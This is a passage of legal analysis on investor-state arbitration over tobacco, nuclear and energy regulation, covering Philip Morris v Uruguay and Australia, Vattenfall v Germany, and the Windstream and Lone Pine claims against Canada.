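Deference was especially important to the decision on the 80% warnings. Philip Morris alleged that Uruguay had introduced them to punish Mailhos, a domestic company with at least three quarters of the market. Mailhos had evaded the one-version rule by selling variants of its Coronado brand under new names, such as Madison and Ocean, and Abascal had proposed warnings of 90% in response. The documents indicated that the decree came from the president's office, where a member of the advisory commission had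 separately proposed larger warnings. The tribunal found no intention to punish anyone. It conceded that 80% was arbitrary in the sense that the government could have picked 75% or 85%, but the government had to choose some figure.

Philip Morris also failed to show that Uruguay had defeated its legitimate expectations. In 2002 the country's president had granted Abal tax exemptions to expand production, but the tribunal found no evidence that Uruguay had ever given the company a specific undertaking about tobacco regulation, and a general law such as the trademark statute did not count as one. The tribunal also said that cigarette makers should have expected increasingly strict rules, including rules no other country had tried, because concern about tobacco was so widespread internationally. Methanex had lost a similar argument because of how American regulators already treated its market,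 whereas the warning signs for Philip Morris came largely from outside Uruguay.

Deferring to a government was unusually easy when the product was tobacco. Nobody in the case disputed that cigarettes kill people, and the tribunal stressed the strong scientific consensus that they do. The tribunal did not decide how much to defer to a government when experts disagree about whether a product is dangerous.

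### Gary Born's dissent

Gary Born, the arbitrator appointed by Philip Morris, agreed with almost all of the tribunal's conclusions, including its rejection of the expropriation claim. But in his *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion* (2016), he found the one-version rule manifestly arbitrary and disproportionate. He pointed out that no other country had adopted such a rule and that the international rules on tobacco neither required nor contemplated it. According to The IPKat (2016), a blog on intellectual property law, he also argued that companies could use "alibi brands" like those of Mailhos to achieve exactly what Uruguay was trying to prevent.

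The majority answered that an investment treaty does not stop a state from being the first to try something. It thought a new kind of rule was likely to cover too much in some respects and too little in others. It also recorded Uruguay's explanation that a separate brand does not invite the same comparison as two colours of Marlboro. The survey project's finding that 91% of smokers believed companies were still selling the same cigarettes under different names gives Born some support here. But a loophole shows only that a rule is incomplete, and governments often close loopholes later. The majority also relied on the rule's relatively minor impact on Abal. If the rule had ruined the company, it would have been harder to defend after so little preparation.

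Born also rejected the margin of appreciation. According to the IPKat, he thought the concept developed under the European Convention on Human Rights and that nothing in the Swiss treaty gives a state such a margin. The majority could not point to any such wording in the treaty, but argued that governments, not arbitrators, are responsible for public health, and cited earlier tribunals that had deferred to regulators. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Philip Morris v Uruguay* (2016) presents the arbitrators as agreeing on the principles and differing only on how to apply them to the one-version rule. This overlooks their disagreement about how closely a tribunal should examine a government's reasons.

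Born also objected to how the Uruguayan courts had treated Abal. The Supreme Court had upheld the tobacco law on the understanding that it did not let the ministry require warnings larger than 50%. The highest administrative court then read the same law as allowing 80% and upheld the decree. Abal lost both cases on contradictory readings of one statute, and it had no court left in which to argue that the law, as the administrative court had read it, was unconstitutional. Born called this a denial of justice, which is a breach of fair and equitable treatment by a country's courts. The majority found the outcome surprising but not serious enough to qualify. A government can therefore face a plausible claim over how its courts handle a challenge to a policy, even if the policy is sound.

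### What the case against Uruguay cost

The ICSID tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million of Uruguay's $10.3 million in costs, plus about $1.5 million for the fees and expenses of the arbitrators and ICSID. Philip Morris put its own costs at $16.9 million. The tribunal noted that the two sides had together spent more than the amount in dispute.

A claim that costs more than it could recover may still be worthwhile for a global company if it discourages other governments from copying a rule. According to The IPKat, campaign groups cite the case as an example of regulatory chill. Uruguay won and kept its rules, but the arbitration took more than six years, and the costs order left it to pay up to $3.3 million of its own expenses.

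### Australia and the move to Hong Kong

Australia went further than Uruguay by requiring plain packaging, which removes logos and brand colours from cigarette packets and leaves the brand name in a standard typeface. The government announced the policy in April 2010. The trade agreement between the United States and Australia does not provide for investor-state arbitration, so Philip Morris's American parent could not bring a treaty claim. Hong Kong's 1993 investment treaty with Australia did provide for it, and in February 2011 Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company, acquired the shares in the Australian business. It notified Australia of a dispute four months later and began arbitration in November 2011, when Parliament passed the law.

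The tribunal rejected Australia's first objection, that Philip Morris Asia had acquired the shares too late, because the company already owned them when Parliament passed the challenged law. In December 2015 it accepted a different objection, that the claim was an abuse of process, meaning the use of a legal procedure for an improper purpose. The tribunal held that investors commit such an abuse if they restructure to gain a treaty's protection when a specific dispute is already foreseeable. A dispute is foreseeable once there is a reasonable prospect that the government will adopt the measure that leads to the claim.

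Philip Morris argued that the law was still uncertain in February 2011 because Australia had changed prime ministers since announcing plain packaging, and an election had left the new government without a majority. The tribunal held that a dispute can be foreseeable before a law is certain, and noted that the government had never withdrawn its plan. It was not persuaded that tax or other business reasons explained the restructuring, and concluded that the company had restructured mainly to make this claim possible. It dismissed the case without deciding whether plain packaging breached the treaty.

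Philip Morris's ownership of Abal would probably have passed this test, because a Swiss holding company had owned the Uruguayan business since 1999, nine years before the one-version rule. The difficult cases fall between these two. A minister's public announcement of a planned law was enough in Australia, but a consultation paper or a proposal from an opposition party might not be.

Australia's High Court rejected a constitutional challenge by other tobacco companies in 2012 because the government had restricted their property without acquiring any of it. That reasoning would not have settled the treaty claim, since a state can indirectly expropriate property without gaining anything.

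Australia won on a preliminary question, but press reports have put its costs at between A$24 million and A$39 million, and Philip Morris had to repay only part of them. Australia kept plain packaging in force throughout the arbitration, but New Zealand delayed its own version of the law. The countries negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership also added a clause that lets governments exclude tobacco measures from arbitration.

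## Vattenfall and Germany's nuclear phase-out

Vattenfall, a Swedish energy company, lost two German nuclear power plants in 2011, when Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster. Germany ended the use of the plants altogether, whereas Uruguay and Australia had left cigarettes on sale. Vattenfall challenged the closures in investor-state arbitration and in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which partly agreed with the company in 2016. The arbitrators never decided whether Germany had breached the investment treaty, because the two sides settled in 2021 and Germany agreed to pay Vattenfall €1.425 billion.

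The court's rulings explain Germany's payment better than the investment treaty does, though the pending arbitration may have raised the amount. Critics of investment treaties still often cite the case as one in which a treaty forced a country to pay for giving up nuclear power.

### Quotas instead of closing dates

In 2000 and 2001 the German government negotiated an exit from nuclear power with the companies that ran the plants, and parliament put the agreement into law in April 2002. The law gave each plant a quota of electricity it could generate from 1 January 2000 and required the plant to close once it had used up the quota, but set no closing dates. The quotas added up to about 2.6 million gigawatt-hours (GWh). The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) equates this to about 262 years of output from one plant generating 10,000 GWh a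 year.

The government based the quotas on a standard operating life of 32 years, so that owners could recover their investment and earn an adequate profit. It also guaranteed, on certain conditions, that the plants could operate undisturbed in the meantime. Because each quota was an amount of electricity, a plant that stood idle for a year could run a year longer. Owners could also transfer quota between plants, generally from older ones to newer ones.

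The government that took office in 2009 wanted to use nuclear power for longer while the country moved to other sources. On 28 October 2010 parliament voted to add more than 1.8 million GWh to the quotas, enough for an average of 12 more years per plant. The extension took effect in mid-December.

Germany's 2010 extension of reactor operating lives lasted less than eight months. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck Japan, and three reactor cores melted down at the Fukushima plant. Germany's environment ministry announced a moratorium on nuclear power five days after the tsunami. A law of 31 July 2011 then cancelled the extension and gave every plant a fixed closing date for the first time, with the last closures in 2022.

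### Why Vattenfall could not use its quota

The 2011 law kept the quotas from 2002 but limited the time companies had to use them. Vattenfall's plants at Krümmel and Brunsbüttel were in the first group, which lost the right to generate electricity when the law took effect on 6 August 2011. Brunsbüttel still had about 11,000 GWh of unused quota. Krümmel had 88,245 GWh, two thirds of the unused quota in the group.

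Vattenfall could transfer quota to other plants in which it held a share, but none of them could use much more. The Constitutional Court expected about 46,000 GWh to go unused within the company, roughly two thirds of its remaining quota at the end of 2010. The 46,000 GWh is less than the combined quota of the two closed plants, partly because the energy company E.ON owned half of Krümmel.

RWE, a German competitor, also had too little running time to use its full quota. It held a large quota from its Mülheim-Kärlich plant, which had already closed permanently. The government had granted this quota in a settlement in which RWE dropped a liability suit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. The court expected RWE to leave between 36,000 and 42,000 GWh unused, about a fifth of its remaining quota. The remaining plants of E.ON and EnBW, the other two large operators, could legally run for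 longer than their quotas allowed, with spare capacity of at least 35,000 GWh at E.ON and 9,000 GWh at EnBW.

Vattenfall and RWE could in principle have sold their surplus to their competitors E.ON and EnBW, the only possible buyers. But E.ON and EnBW together could absorb only about half of it and, as the only buyers, could largely set the price. The Federal Constitutional Court concluded that the possibility of such sales did not make up for the loss.

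Parliament had also given Krümmel a shorter life than its competitors' plants. Krümmel started up in March 1984 and reached only 27 years, while all the others reached nearly 32 years or more. Grafenrheinfeld, an older E.ON plant, was allowed to continue. The government pointed to Krümmel's long outages, for which it held the operators responsible. The court replied that the 2002 law had put owners under no time pressure, so they had been free to stop for repairs. It also found no specific safety defect that would explain closing Krümmel with the first group. Reactors of its type had more reportable incidents on average, but nobody had shown that Krümmel itself was inadequate.

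### What the Constitutional Court decided

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall filed constitutional complaints against the 2011 law. They did not challenge the original decision to phase out nuclear power, as the court noted in its summary, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016).

Vattenfall first had to show that it was entitled to bring a constitutional complaint. Germany's constitution protects private owners from the state, and companies that German public bodies control cannot normally rely on that protection. The Swedish state ultimately owned all of Vattenfall. The court made an exception because a company belonging to a foreign state would otherwise have had no way to challenge the statute in Germany, although its private competitors could. The court also relied on the freedom that European Union law gives companies to set up businesses in other member states.

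The court then held that Germany had not expropriated anyone. Under the German constitution, expropriation requires the state to acquire the property for itself or for someone else, and Germany had acquired nothing. Australia's High Court had made a similar distinction in the plain packaging case. The German court held, however, that a law that takes away the use of property must still be proportionate, and in some cases it is proportionate only if the owner receives compensation.

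Under this test, parliament could cancel the 2010 extension without paying for the lost 12 years. The companies had done nothing to earn the extra quota, which came from a political decision about energy supply, and they had not held it long enough to reorganise their businesses around it.

The companies objected that parliament had contradicted itself within months, although Fukushima had revealed nothing new about the safety of German reactors. The court agreed that there were no new findings about the danger. It still accepted the change of policy, because a nuclear accident is extremely unlikely but could do enormous damage, and how much of that risk a society will tolerate is largely a political question. An event that only makes people more aware of a known risk can therefore justify stricter rules. The court deferred to the legislature on a danger much harder to assess than the one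 in Uruguay's tobacco case, where the tribunal had deferred to a government regulating a product everyone agreed was deadly.

The court limited this deference where investors had good reason to rely on the existing law. In such cases, it said, a wish to follow public opinion would often be too weak a reason for a sudden change. It applied this to the 2002 quotas, which parliament had granted as compensation when it ended the companies' right to run their plants indefinitely, and which it had intended the companies to plan around. Parliament could take the quotas back only if it showed that honouring them would seriously harm the public.

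The court found no such harm. Vattenfall and RWE together stood to lose between 81,000 and 88,000 GWh, or about eight and a half years of output from one plant. The programme had allowed 262 such years in total. Parliament could have avoided the loss by staggering the closures differently, without moving the final closing date. The 2011 law was therefore unconstitutional insofar as it stopped the two companies from using their quotas and offered them nothing in exchange.

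The phase-out law was also unconstitutional because it made no provision for money that companies had spent in reliance on the 2010 extension. RWE, for example, argued that it would have closed its Biblis A reactor in mid-2011 without further investment if parliament had not extended the reactor's life. The court protected only investments made between the parliamentary vote of 28 October 2010 and the moratorium notice of 16 March 2011. It did not protect investments based on earlier announcements, including the governing parties' 2009 coalition agreement, because companies that invest before parliament votes do so at their own risk.

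The court awarded no money. It left the closing dates in force and gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct the law. Parliament could let some plants run longer, make sure companies could sell quota on reasonable terms, or pay compensation. The compensation had to be adequate but could be less than the full value of the lost electricity.

### The repair law that never took effect

Parliament responded with an amendment dated 10 July 2018, which offered compensation for unused quotas and wasted investments. Because the payments might count as state aid, the amendment was to take effect only when the European Commission approved it or issued a binding statement that approval was unnecessary.

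Germany never made a formal application. It obtained a letter from the Commission's competition department informally assessing that none was necessary, and the environment ministry announced that the amendment had taken effect. Vattenfall went back to court. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020), the judges held that a letter expressly non-binding under EU rules could not be a binding statement, so the amendment had never become law.

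The judges added that the law would have been inadequate in any case, because its terms for compensating unused quota did not make the interference with the companies' property proportionate. More than two years after the deadline, Germany still had no valid remedy and was still required to provide one as soon as possible.

### Nine years of arbitration

Vattenfall began its arbitration on 14 May 2012, more than four years before the Constitutional Court ruled. It relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral treaty from the 1990s that protects energy investments. The claimants were the Swedish parent company and four German companies, including the operators of Krümmel and Brunsbüttel. They alleged that Germany had expropriated their investments, treated them unfairly and discriminated against them, failed to protect their investments, and breached obligations it had entered into with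 them.

Germany denied the claims and disputed the tribunal's jurisdiction on several grounds. In ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021), the tribunal described the dispute as being about whether owners should be compensated when a democratic decision closes their plants before the end of their economic life, not about the phase-out itself.

UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)* puts the claim at €4.7 billion. Other published figures are lower or higher, partly because the claim kept changing. Including interest since 2011 raises the total. Vattenfall's claim also covered a German tax on nuclear fuel, and both sides' experts had to revise their calculations after the Constitutional Court ruled on that tax in 2017. The tribunal later asked for further evidence on damages, and the parties disagreed over the valuation date.

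Vattenfall then reduced the claim six times between 2019 and 2021. One reduction reflected the sale of salvaged parts, and the others followed sales of Krümmel's quota, mostly to E.ON's nuclear subsidiary. After a first sale in 2019, Krümmel's operator sold or agreed to sell another 29,000 GWh in 2020. The Constitutional Court had thought it unreasonable to expect Vattenfall to make such sales, but they reduced its loss.

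The arbitration moved slowly from the start. Vattenfall's first choice of arbitrator, Daniel Price, resigned in January 2013 after Germany had repeatedly questioned him about his disclosures. Later that year the tribunal refused to dismiss the fuel tax claims early, and in 2014 it refused to decide jurisdiction separately. It broadcast its main hearing online in 2016. When the Constitutional Court ruled that December, the tribunal asked both sides what the judgment meant for their case, which led to another year of submissions.

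In March 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Achmea case that an arbitration clause in a treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia was incompatible with EU law. Germany then argued that Vattenfall's tribunal had no jurisdiction, since Sweden and Germany were both member states. The tribunal rejected this objection on 31 August 2018 and left Germany's other objections for later. The EU has since tried to end arbitrations brought by investors from one member state against another, and many European states have left the Energy Charter Treaty.

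Germany tried to remove all three arbitrators in November 2018 and again in April 2020. The first request came shortly after the tribunal had sent the parties questions about jurisdiction and damages. The second came after Germany had questioned Charles Brower, Price's replacement, about a partly dissenting opinion he had written in a solar power case against Spain. The head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a separate body in The Hague, advised on both requests, and ICSID rejected them. The two requests suspended the case for more than six months in total.

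The tribunal came closest to ruling on liability in April 2019, when it proposed to decide jurisdiction and liability first and leave damages for later. Vattenfall agreed, but Germany strongly objected, and the tribunal dropped the idea less than three weeks later. In November 2020 it held a hearing on damages by video without having ruled on liability. The hearing does not suggest that Vattenfall was winning, because the tribunal had kept all the remaining questions together.

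### How strong the treaty claim was

Vattenfall had a better claim to legitimate expectations than Methanex or Philip Morris, neither of which could cite a specific promise. The German government had negotiated the 2002 phase-out with the nuclear companies, given each plant a quota, and guaranteed that each could operate until it used up its quota. A tribunal that followed the Methanex rule could have treated this as a specific commitment. The Constitutional Court's finding that Germany had no good reason to treat Krümmel worse than other plants would also have supported a claim of arbitrary treatment.

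Vattenfall would have found it harder to argue that it had a legitimate expectation of keeping the 2010 extension. Parliament had granted the extension against strong political opposition only months before cancelling it, and had asked for no particular investment in return. Germany could also have shown that it had not singled out a foreign company, since the German company RWE suffered under the same law and E.ON, also German, lost its half of Krümmel.

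The expropriation claim would have depended on whether the tribunal compared the loss with the value of each plant or of Vattenfall's wider business. Krümmel and Brunsbüttel had no profitable use once they could no longer generate electricity, so an arbitrator who looked at each plant separately might have found a substantial deprivation. Chemtura's and Philip Morris's expropriation claims had failed because their wider businesses survived. Vattenfall also kept a quota that it could sell, although its competitors could largely dictate the price.

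### Two remedies for the same loss

The German constitution and the treaty gave companies overlapping protections, but only foreign investors could bring a treaty claim. Domestic companies could bring a constitutional complaint, while Vattenfall could do so only through an exception.

The treaty's standard for expropriation was more favourable to investors because it covers measures with an equivalent effect even if the state acquires nothing. The treaty also requires compensation at fair market value, whereas the Constitutional Court would have accepted less. However, the court's proportionality test let it protect the companies against part of their losses without finding an expropriation. A treaty's fair and equitable treatment standard can also protect investors without such a finding.

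Arbitrators might have given more weight than the constitutional court did to the process behind the 2011 law. The companies complained that parliament had acted too quickly and on poor information, but the court held that the constitution does not separately require parliament to investigate the facts or give reasons. Investment tribunals often look closely at how a government reached its decision, as one did in Chemtura's case.

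The remedies also differed in how easily a company could collect compensation after winning. The Constitutional Court left the solution to parliament, and when parliament failed to provide one, Vattenfall had to sue again. An arbitral tribunal could have ordered Germany to pay a fixed sum, and Vattenfall could have enforced that award in the courts of other countries. But the Constitutional Court ruled on the central questions within about five years of the 2011 law, while the arbitrators had not done so after nine.

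A company that pursues both routes should not be compensated twice for the same loss. The court ruled out compensating a company for both a lost quota and the investments that depended on it, and Vattenfall deducted the proceeds of its quota sales from its treaty claim. Any payment under the repair law would presumably have reduced the claim in the same way.

### The 2021 settlement

In March 2021 the parties suspended the arbitration, four weeks before their final submissions were due. On 25 March, Germany signed an agreement with Vattenfall and the other nuclear operators to pay them a total of about €2.428 billion.

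| Company | Treaty claim | Constitutional complaint | Position under the 2011 law, as projected in 2016 | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | Yes | Yes | About 46,000 GWh of quota unusable | €1,425 million |
| RWE | No | Yes | 36,000 to 42,000 GWh unusable | €880 million |
| EnBW | No | No | At least 9,000 GWh of spare capacity | €80 million |
| E.ON | No | Yes | At least 35,000 GWh of spare capacity | €42.5 million |

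The payments broadly follow the Constitutional Court's judgment. Vattenfall and RWE, the two companies that could not use their quotas, received 95% of the money. EnBW and E.ON had enough capacity to use theirs, so their much smaller payments probably compensated them for investments they had made in reliance on the 2010 extension.

Vattenfall received about 30% of the €4.7 billion that UNCTAD records as its claim. This is slightly below the 35% average for successful treaty claimants, although the comparison is loose because Vattenfall had also earned money from selling quota. Vattenfall and Germany each paid their own arbitration costs and half of the tribunal's costs. On 1 November 2021, Vattenfall asked to end the case, and the tribunal recorded its discontinuance on 9 November.

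### Whether the treaty made Germany pay

Germany's constitution required a remedy. By the time of the settlement, the Constitutional Court had twice found that the 2011 law violated Vattenfall's property rights. Parliament could in theory have let some plants run longer instead of paying, but that would have undercut the law's purpose. The Energy Charter Treaty did not oblige Germany to pay anyone, because no tribunal ever held that Germany had breached it.

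The payments to the other companies are the best evidence that the treaty was not the main reason Germany paid. RWE, EnBW and E.ON had no treaty claim, yet together they received just over €1 billion, about 41% of the total. EnBW had not filed a constitutional complaint either. If Germany had been paying only to end the arbitration, it would have had no reason to pay these three companies.

Critics of investment arbitration can accept all of this and still argue that the treaty increased what Germany paid. The court had required only adequate compensation, but Germany also faced a claim for billions of euros before arbitrators whom it had twice tried to remove. It could not appeal against an award, and its legal costs were growing. A government in that position might reasonably pay more than its constitution requires to end both disputes. The prospect of a large award could also have helped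 the other companies, if it made Germany keener to settle with the whole industry at once.

This argument is plausible but hard to test. Vattenfall received 62% more than RWE, although in 2016 the court had expected the two to lose similar amounts of quota. The treaty claim might explain part of the gap. But by 2021, several years of generation and quota sales had changed how much each company had left, so the 2016 projections are a poor guide to what the payments should have been.

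The timing fits either explanation. The Constitutional Court published its second ruling on 12 November 2020, the damages hearing opened nine days later, and Germany settled within about four months of both. Like Canada in its dispute with Ethyl, Germany had lost a domestic case while an arbitration was pending, and it resolved both together. But Canada withdrew its restriction on MMT, while Germany paid the companies and kept its phase-out.

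## Moratoria pending further study in Canada

In 2011, two Canadian provinces stopped energy projects while the risks were still under study. Ontario suspended offshore wind development until the science was clearer, and Quebec revoked gas permits under the St Lawrence River during a wider review of fracking. American companies challenged both measures under NAFTA. Windstream Energy won about C$25 million in 2016 because of what Ontario did after the wind moratorium began, not because of the moratorium itself. Lone Pine Resources lost its case over the gas permits in 2022.

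### Windstream's contract

In 2009 Ontario passed a law to attract renewable energy companies by offering them a fixed premium price for their electricity for 20 years. That November Windstream applied to build a 300-megawatt wind farm with 130 turbines in Lake Ontario, near Kingston. On 20 August 2010 it signed a contract with the Ontario Power Authority, a public body that bought electricity for the province. Windstream's press release *NAFTA Tribunal Releases Text of Landmark Windstream Energy Award* (CNW, 2016) valued the contract at C$5.2 billion, presumably counting 20 years of revenue before costs. No other offshore wind developer received such a contract.

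Windstream still needed environmental permits and access to the lakebed, which belonged to the province. It also knew the rules were unsettled, because the province had opened a consultation in June 2010 on keeping turbines at least five kilometres from shore. But ministers had promised developers prompt permits, and officials had told Windstream its application had priority.

The contract required Windstream to provide a C$6 million security deposit and to start producing electricity by May 2015, or up to two years later if events outside its control caused a delay. After that, either side could terminate the contract, and the power authority would have to return the deposit.

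### From consultation to moratorium

Two thirds of the public comments on the June proposal opposed offshore wind, and the government became more hesitant that autumn. In November 2010 the environment ministry still expected that further research would not delay any project. By 7 December, officials from three ministries were discussing how to move away from offshore wind, perhaps keeping Windstream's project as a pilot. There is no evidence that anyone told Windstream, which was still spending money on the project.

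In January 2011 the environment minister, John Wilkinson, asked his deputy how the wind farm would affect drinking water, among other things, and the deputy could not answer. Wilkinson later testified that he decided immediately that he could not accept offshore wind. The rest of the government took longer to decide, and on 24 January an adviser at the energy ministry was still telling colleagues that the province would respect the contract and let the project proceed.

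Officials told Windstream about the moratorium in a telephone call on 11 February. They said the project was not cancelled and would go ahead once the scientific studies were complete. The same day, the government issued a press release headed "Ontario Rules Out Offshore Wind Projects". The government did not change its wind regulations, which still allowed offshore wind.

### Why Ontario's conduct was unfair

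In its September 2016 award, the tribunal found nothing wrongful in the moratorium or the process that led to it. Ontario could have been more open with Windstream, and it had unannounced reasons for the moratorium, including the cost of offshore wind to consumers and an approaching election. But the tribunal accepted that officials were genuinely concerned that they lacked the science to set a safe distance from the shore, and it could not find that the other motives had predominated. On this reasoning, mixed motives do not by themselves make a moratorium wrongful.

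The arbitrators were more critical of Ontario's conduct afterward. The province drew up several research plans but dropped many of the projects in them, some for lack of money. The studies it completed led to no change in the rules. At the hearing in 2016, Canada's lawyers confirmed that Ontario planned no more studies, although it had publicly justified the moratorium mainly by the need for further research.

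The tribunal gave even more weight to Ontario's handling of the contract. The government left the power authority to negotiate with Windstream over a moratorium the authority had not imposed, and gave it no instructions despite having the legal power to do so. The authority accepted that the delay was outside Windstream's control and agreed to waive one of its rights to terminate, but it refused to let Windstream build a solar project instead. The government also rejected a proposal to treat the wind farm as a research project, which could have addressed the questions behind the moratorium. The tribunal found that by May 2012 the delay had given the authority a right to terminate the contract, and the project could no longer attract finance.

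Ontario had two acceptable ways to end this "legal and contractual limbo". It could have finished the research promptly, written the rules and revived the contract, or excluded offshore wind from its regulations and terminated the contract lawfully. Ontario breached the standard of fair and equitable treatment by doing neither within a reasonable time. Windstream won on this point even under NAFTA's narrow version of the standard.

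The tribunal did not define a reasonable time. The project lost access to finance about 15 months after the moratorium began, but the arbitrators also considered Ontario's inaction in the following years. Another tribunal could set the limit earlier or later, particularly if the research was difficult and the government was actually doing it.

Windstream also complained that Ontario had treated TransCanada, a Canadian energy company, better by compensating it and giving it a new project after cancelling a gas plant. The tribunal rejected this claim because the two companies were not in like circumstances, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

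### An 81% loss without expropriation

Windstream argued that the moratorium had destroyed its investment. It said nobody would finance a wind farm that could not open before the power authority gained the right to cancel its contract, even if the authority promised not to use that right. The tribunal agreed that the project could no longer meet its deadline, but rejected the expropriation claim because the contract was still formally in force, so the parties could renegotiate it. More importantly, Windstream still had its C$6 million deposit, which the arbitrators considered substantial compared with the value of the whole investment.

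This is hard to reconcile with the tribunal's own figures. The tribunal valued the project at C$31.2 million, so the deposit was only about 19% of the total. It also held that the contract had no value at the date of the award because nobody had revived it. On these figures, Windstream had lost about 81% of its investment, yet the tribunal did not consider that a substantial deprivation. Windstream had also pledged the deposit as a guarantee, so getting it back would not give the company any part of a wind farm.

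A stricter reading of the law supports the result. The tribunal quoted an earlier NAFTA decision that required a "radical deprivation" of an owner's use of its investment, and a company left with a fifth of its investment's value might not meet that test. But under this approach, a temporary halt will rarely count as expropriation while the investor has a contract in force and can recover some money, even if the project has no realistic chance of going ahead.

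### From C$568.5 million to C$25.2 million

Windstream claimed C$568.5 million, according to UNCTAD's *Windstream Energy v. Canada (I)*. The company's main valuation used discounted cash flow, a method the tribunal rejected because the project was at too early a stage. Windstream had a guaranteed price and a grid connection, but not the site or the permits. Buyers in the industry do not usually value a project by its future income until its financing is in place.

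The arbitrators looked instead at what buyers had paid for comparable projects in Europe, relying mainly on Jérôme Guillet, an expert for Canada. Seven early-stage projects had sold for between €10,000 and about €100,000 per megawatt. The average was about €60,000 and the median about €80,000, so the tribunal took the midpoint:

- 300 megawatts at €70,000 each came to €21 million, or C$31.2 million at the exchange rate on the date of the award.
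- Subtracting the C$6 million deposit, which Windstream had not lost, left C$25.2 million.

The tribunal then compared the project's value with Windstream's spending. Windstream put its sunk costs at C$17.4 million, including the deposit, while Canada accepted less than C$2 million up to May 2012. The tribunal estimated these costs at C$8 million to C$10 million. It saw no problem with the project being worth more, because developers usually sell at a premium that reflects their work.

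The choice of method accounts for most of the gap between the claim and the award. One objection to it is that a state can keep damages low by stopping a project early, the same act that causes the loss. Windstream's project was still at an early stage partly because Ontario had not given the company a site or permits. However, Windstream had neither when the moratorium began, and it might never have obtained them.

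The award was about 4% of the claim. Canada also had to pay C$2.9 million for half of Windstream's legal costs, according to IISD's *NAFTA tribunal orders Canada to pay U.S. wind power developer*. Global Affairs Canada reports that Ontario paid the award in full.

### The second Windstream arbitration

The first award left the contract in force, so Windstream looked for new investors and asked to discuss the project with the government and with the Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), which had taken over from the power authority. According to Windstream Energy, Ontario announced after the award that it was finalising the research needed to lift the moratorium. But the province elected a new government in 2018, which repealed the green energy law that December. The IESO terminated the contract in February 2020.

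NAFTA expired a few months later. Its replacement does not let American investors bring treaty arbitrations against Canada, but it gave owners of existing investments three more years to file claims under the old rules. Windstream filed in December 2020, arguing that Ontario had now destroyed its investment, not just damaged it. It sought between C$291.4 million and C$333 million, according to *Windstream Energy LLC USA v The Government of Canada* (2026), the case entry in the online journal Transnational Dispute Management.

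In April 2026 a new tribunal accepted that it had jurisdiction but rejected all of Windstream's claims. It held both sides to the first tribunal's findings of fact and found neither an expropriation nor any further unfair treatment. In a passage it corrected in June, which Transnational Dispute Management reproduced, the tribunal noted that the IESO had been entitled to terminate the contract on its own as long as it returned the deposit, which it did. Each side paid its own costs.

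The first tribunal had given two reasons for rejecting expropriation. The first was that the contract was still in force, which was no longer true after the IESO terminated it. The second still held because Windstream got its deposit back. Windstream's contract allowed the other side to end it after a long delay, and the IESO did so on those terms.

In the second case, Windstream alleged that Ontario had never completed the studies behind the moratorium and had taken no steps to lift it. Canada had lost the first case over the same kind of inaction, but the second award required it to pay nothing more. A state that has compensated an investor for years of uncertainty apparently does not also have to revive the project.

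### Lone Pine and the permits under the St Lawrence

Lone Pine ran its gas business from Canada but had incorporated in Delaware, so it could sue Canada as an American investor. It held rights to explore for gas under the St Lawrence River. In 2011 Quebec's environmental hearings board (BAPE) reported on the province's shale gas industry and recommended a fuller environmental assessment. That June, before the assessment was complete, Quebec's legislature passed a law revoking the oil and gas permits under the river without compensation. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *2022 Year in Review* (2023) describes the revocation as one of a series of measures that eventually led to a ban on fracking.

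Lone Pine Resources called the revocation "arbitrary, capricious, and illegal" in its notice of arbitration, quoted in the Climate Litigation Database's *Lone Pine v. Canada*, and alleged both expropriation and unfair treatment. Global Affairs Canada lists the claim at $118.9 million, while Mealey's *Canada Not Liable For Revocation Of River Fracking Permit, Tribunal Says* puts it at more than $103.6 million. Like Windstream, Lone Pine wanted compensation for the project's lost future value as well as its costs. As a last resort, it asked for only the money it had invested before the law passed.

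The NAFTA tribunal of Albert Jan van den Berg, Brigitte Stern and David Haigh issued its *Final Award* (2022) in November 2022, nine years after Lone Pine filed its claim. The tribunal rejected the claim by two votes to one, according to Lone Pine's parent company, Prairie Provident Resources (2022). The case was one of four NAFTA cases against Canada that ended that year, and Côté notes in *Investissement* that the American investors lost all four.

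Quebec could cite official studies. The award covers both the BAPE's work and the strategic environmental assessment, according to the contents list in Transnational Dispute Management's *Lone Pine Resources Inc v Canada* (2022). The Quebec environmental law centre CQDE (2022) intervened to defend the law under the precautionary principle, which allows a government to act against a serious danger before the science is certain. The centre welcomed the result, but that does not show that the majority adopted the principle. The legislature had already decided to keep drilling out of the river, so Quebec's case did not depend on a promise to restore the permits after more research.

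A majority of the arbitrators held that Quebec's refusal to compensate Lone Pine was not inherently unjust. Haigh (2022) disagreed in *Partial Dissenting Opinion of Arbitrator David R. Haigh K.C*, although he accepted that Lone Pine might have become ambivalent about this argument.

The majority has a good case. If refusing compensation always counted as unfair treatment, investors could recover under one treaty clause what the police powers doctrine bars under another. But a law can have a sound purpose and still place too much of its cost on a few owners, as Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned about the nuclear phase-out.

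### What a state owes while a halt lasts

The two halts differed in almost everything except their stated purpose.

| | Windstream | Lone Pine |
|---|---|---|
| Prior promise | 20-year contract to buy electricity, then assurances that the project was only on hold | Permit to explore for gas |
| Study | Planned after the halt began, mostly never completed | Hearings board report in 2011, with a further assessment to follow |
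| Duration | Indefinite from February 2011 | Permanent from June 2011 |
| Route out | Talks with a public body that had no instructions | None, because the law ended the permit without compensation |
| Result | C$25.2 million for unfair treatment; second claim failed | Canada won by two votes to one |

Both provinces successfully defended their reasons for acting. Canada lost only where a government had called the halt temporary and then failed to do what was needed to end it. The cases suggest that tribunals will judge a temporary halt both by the state's reasons for imposing it and by what the state does while it lasts. A state that says it is waiting for evidence has to gather that evidence. It also has to adjust the deadlines in its existing contracts, or end those contracts lawfully, and give someone the authority to negotiate with the companies affected.

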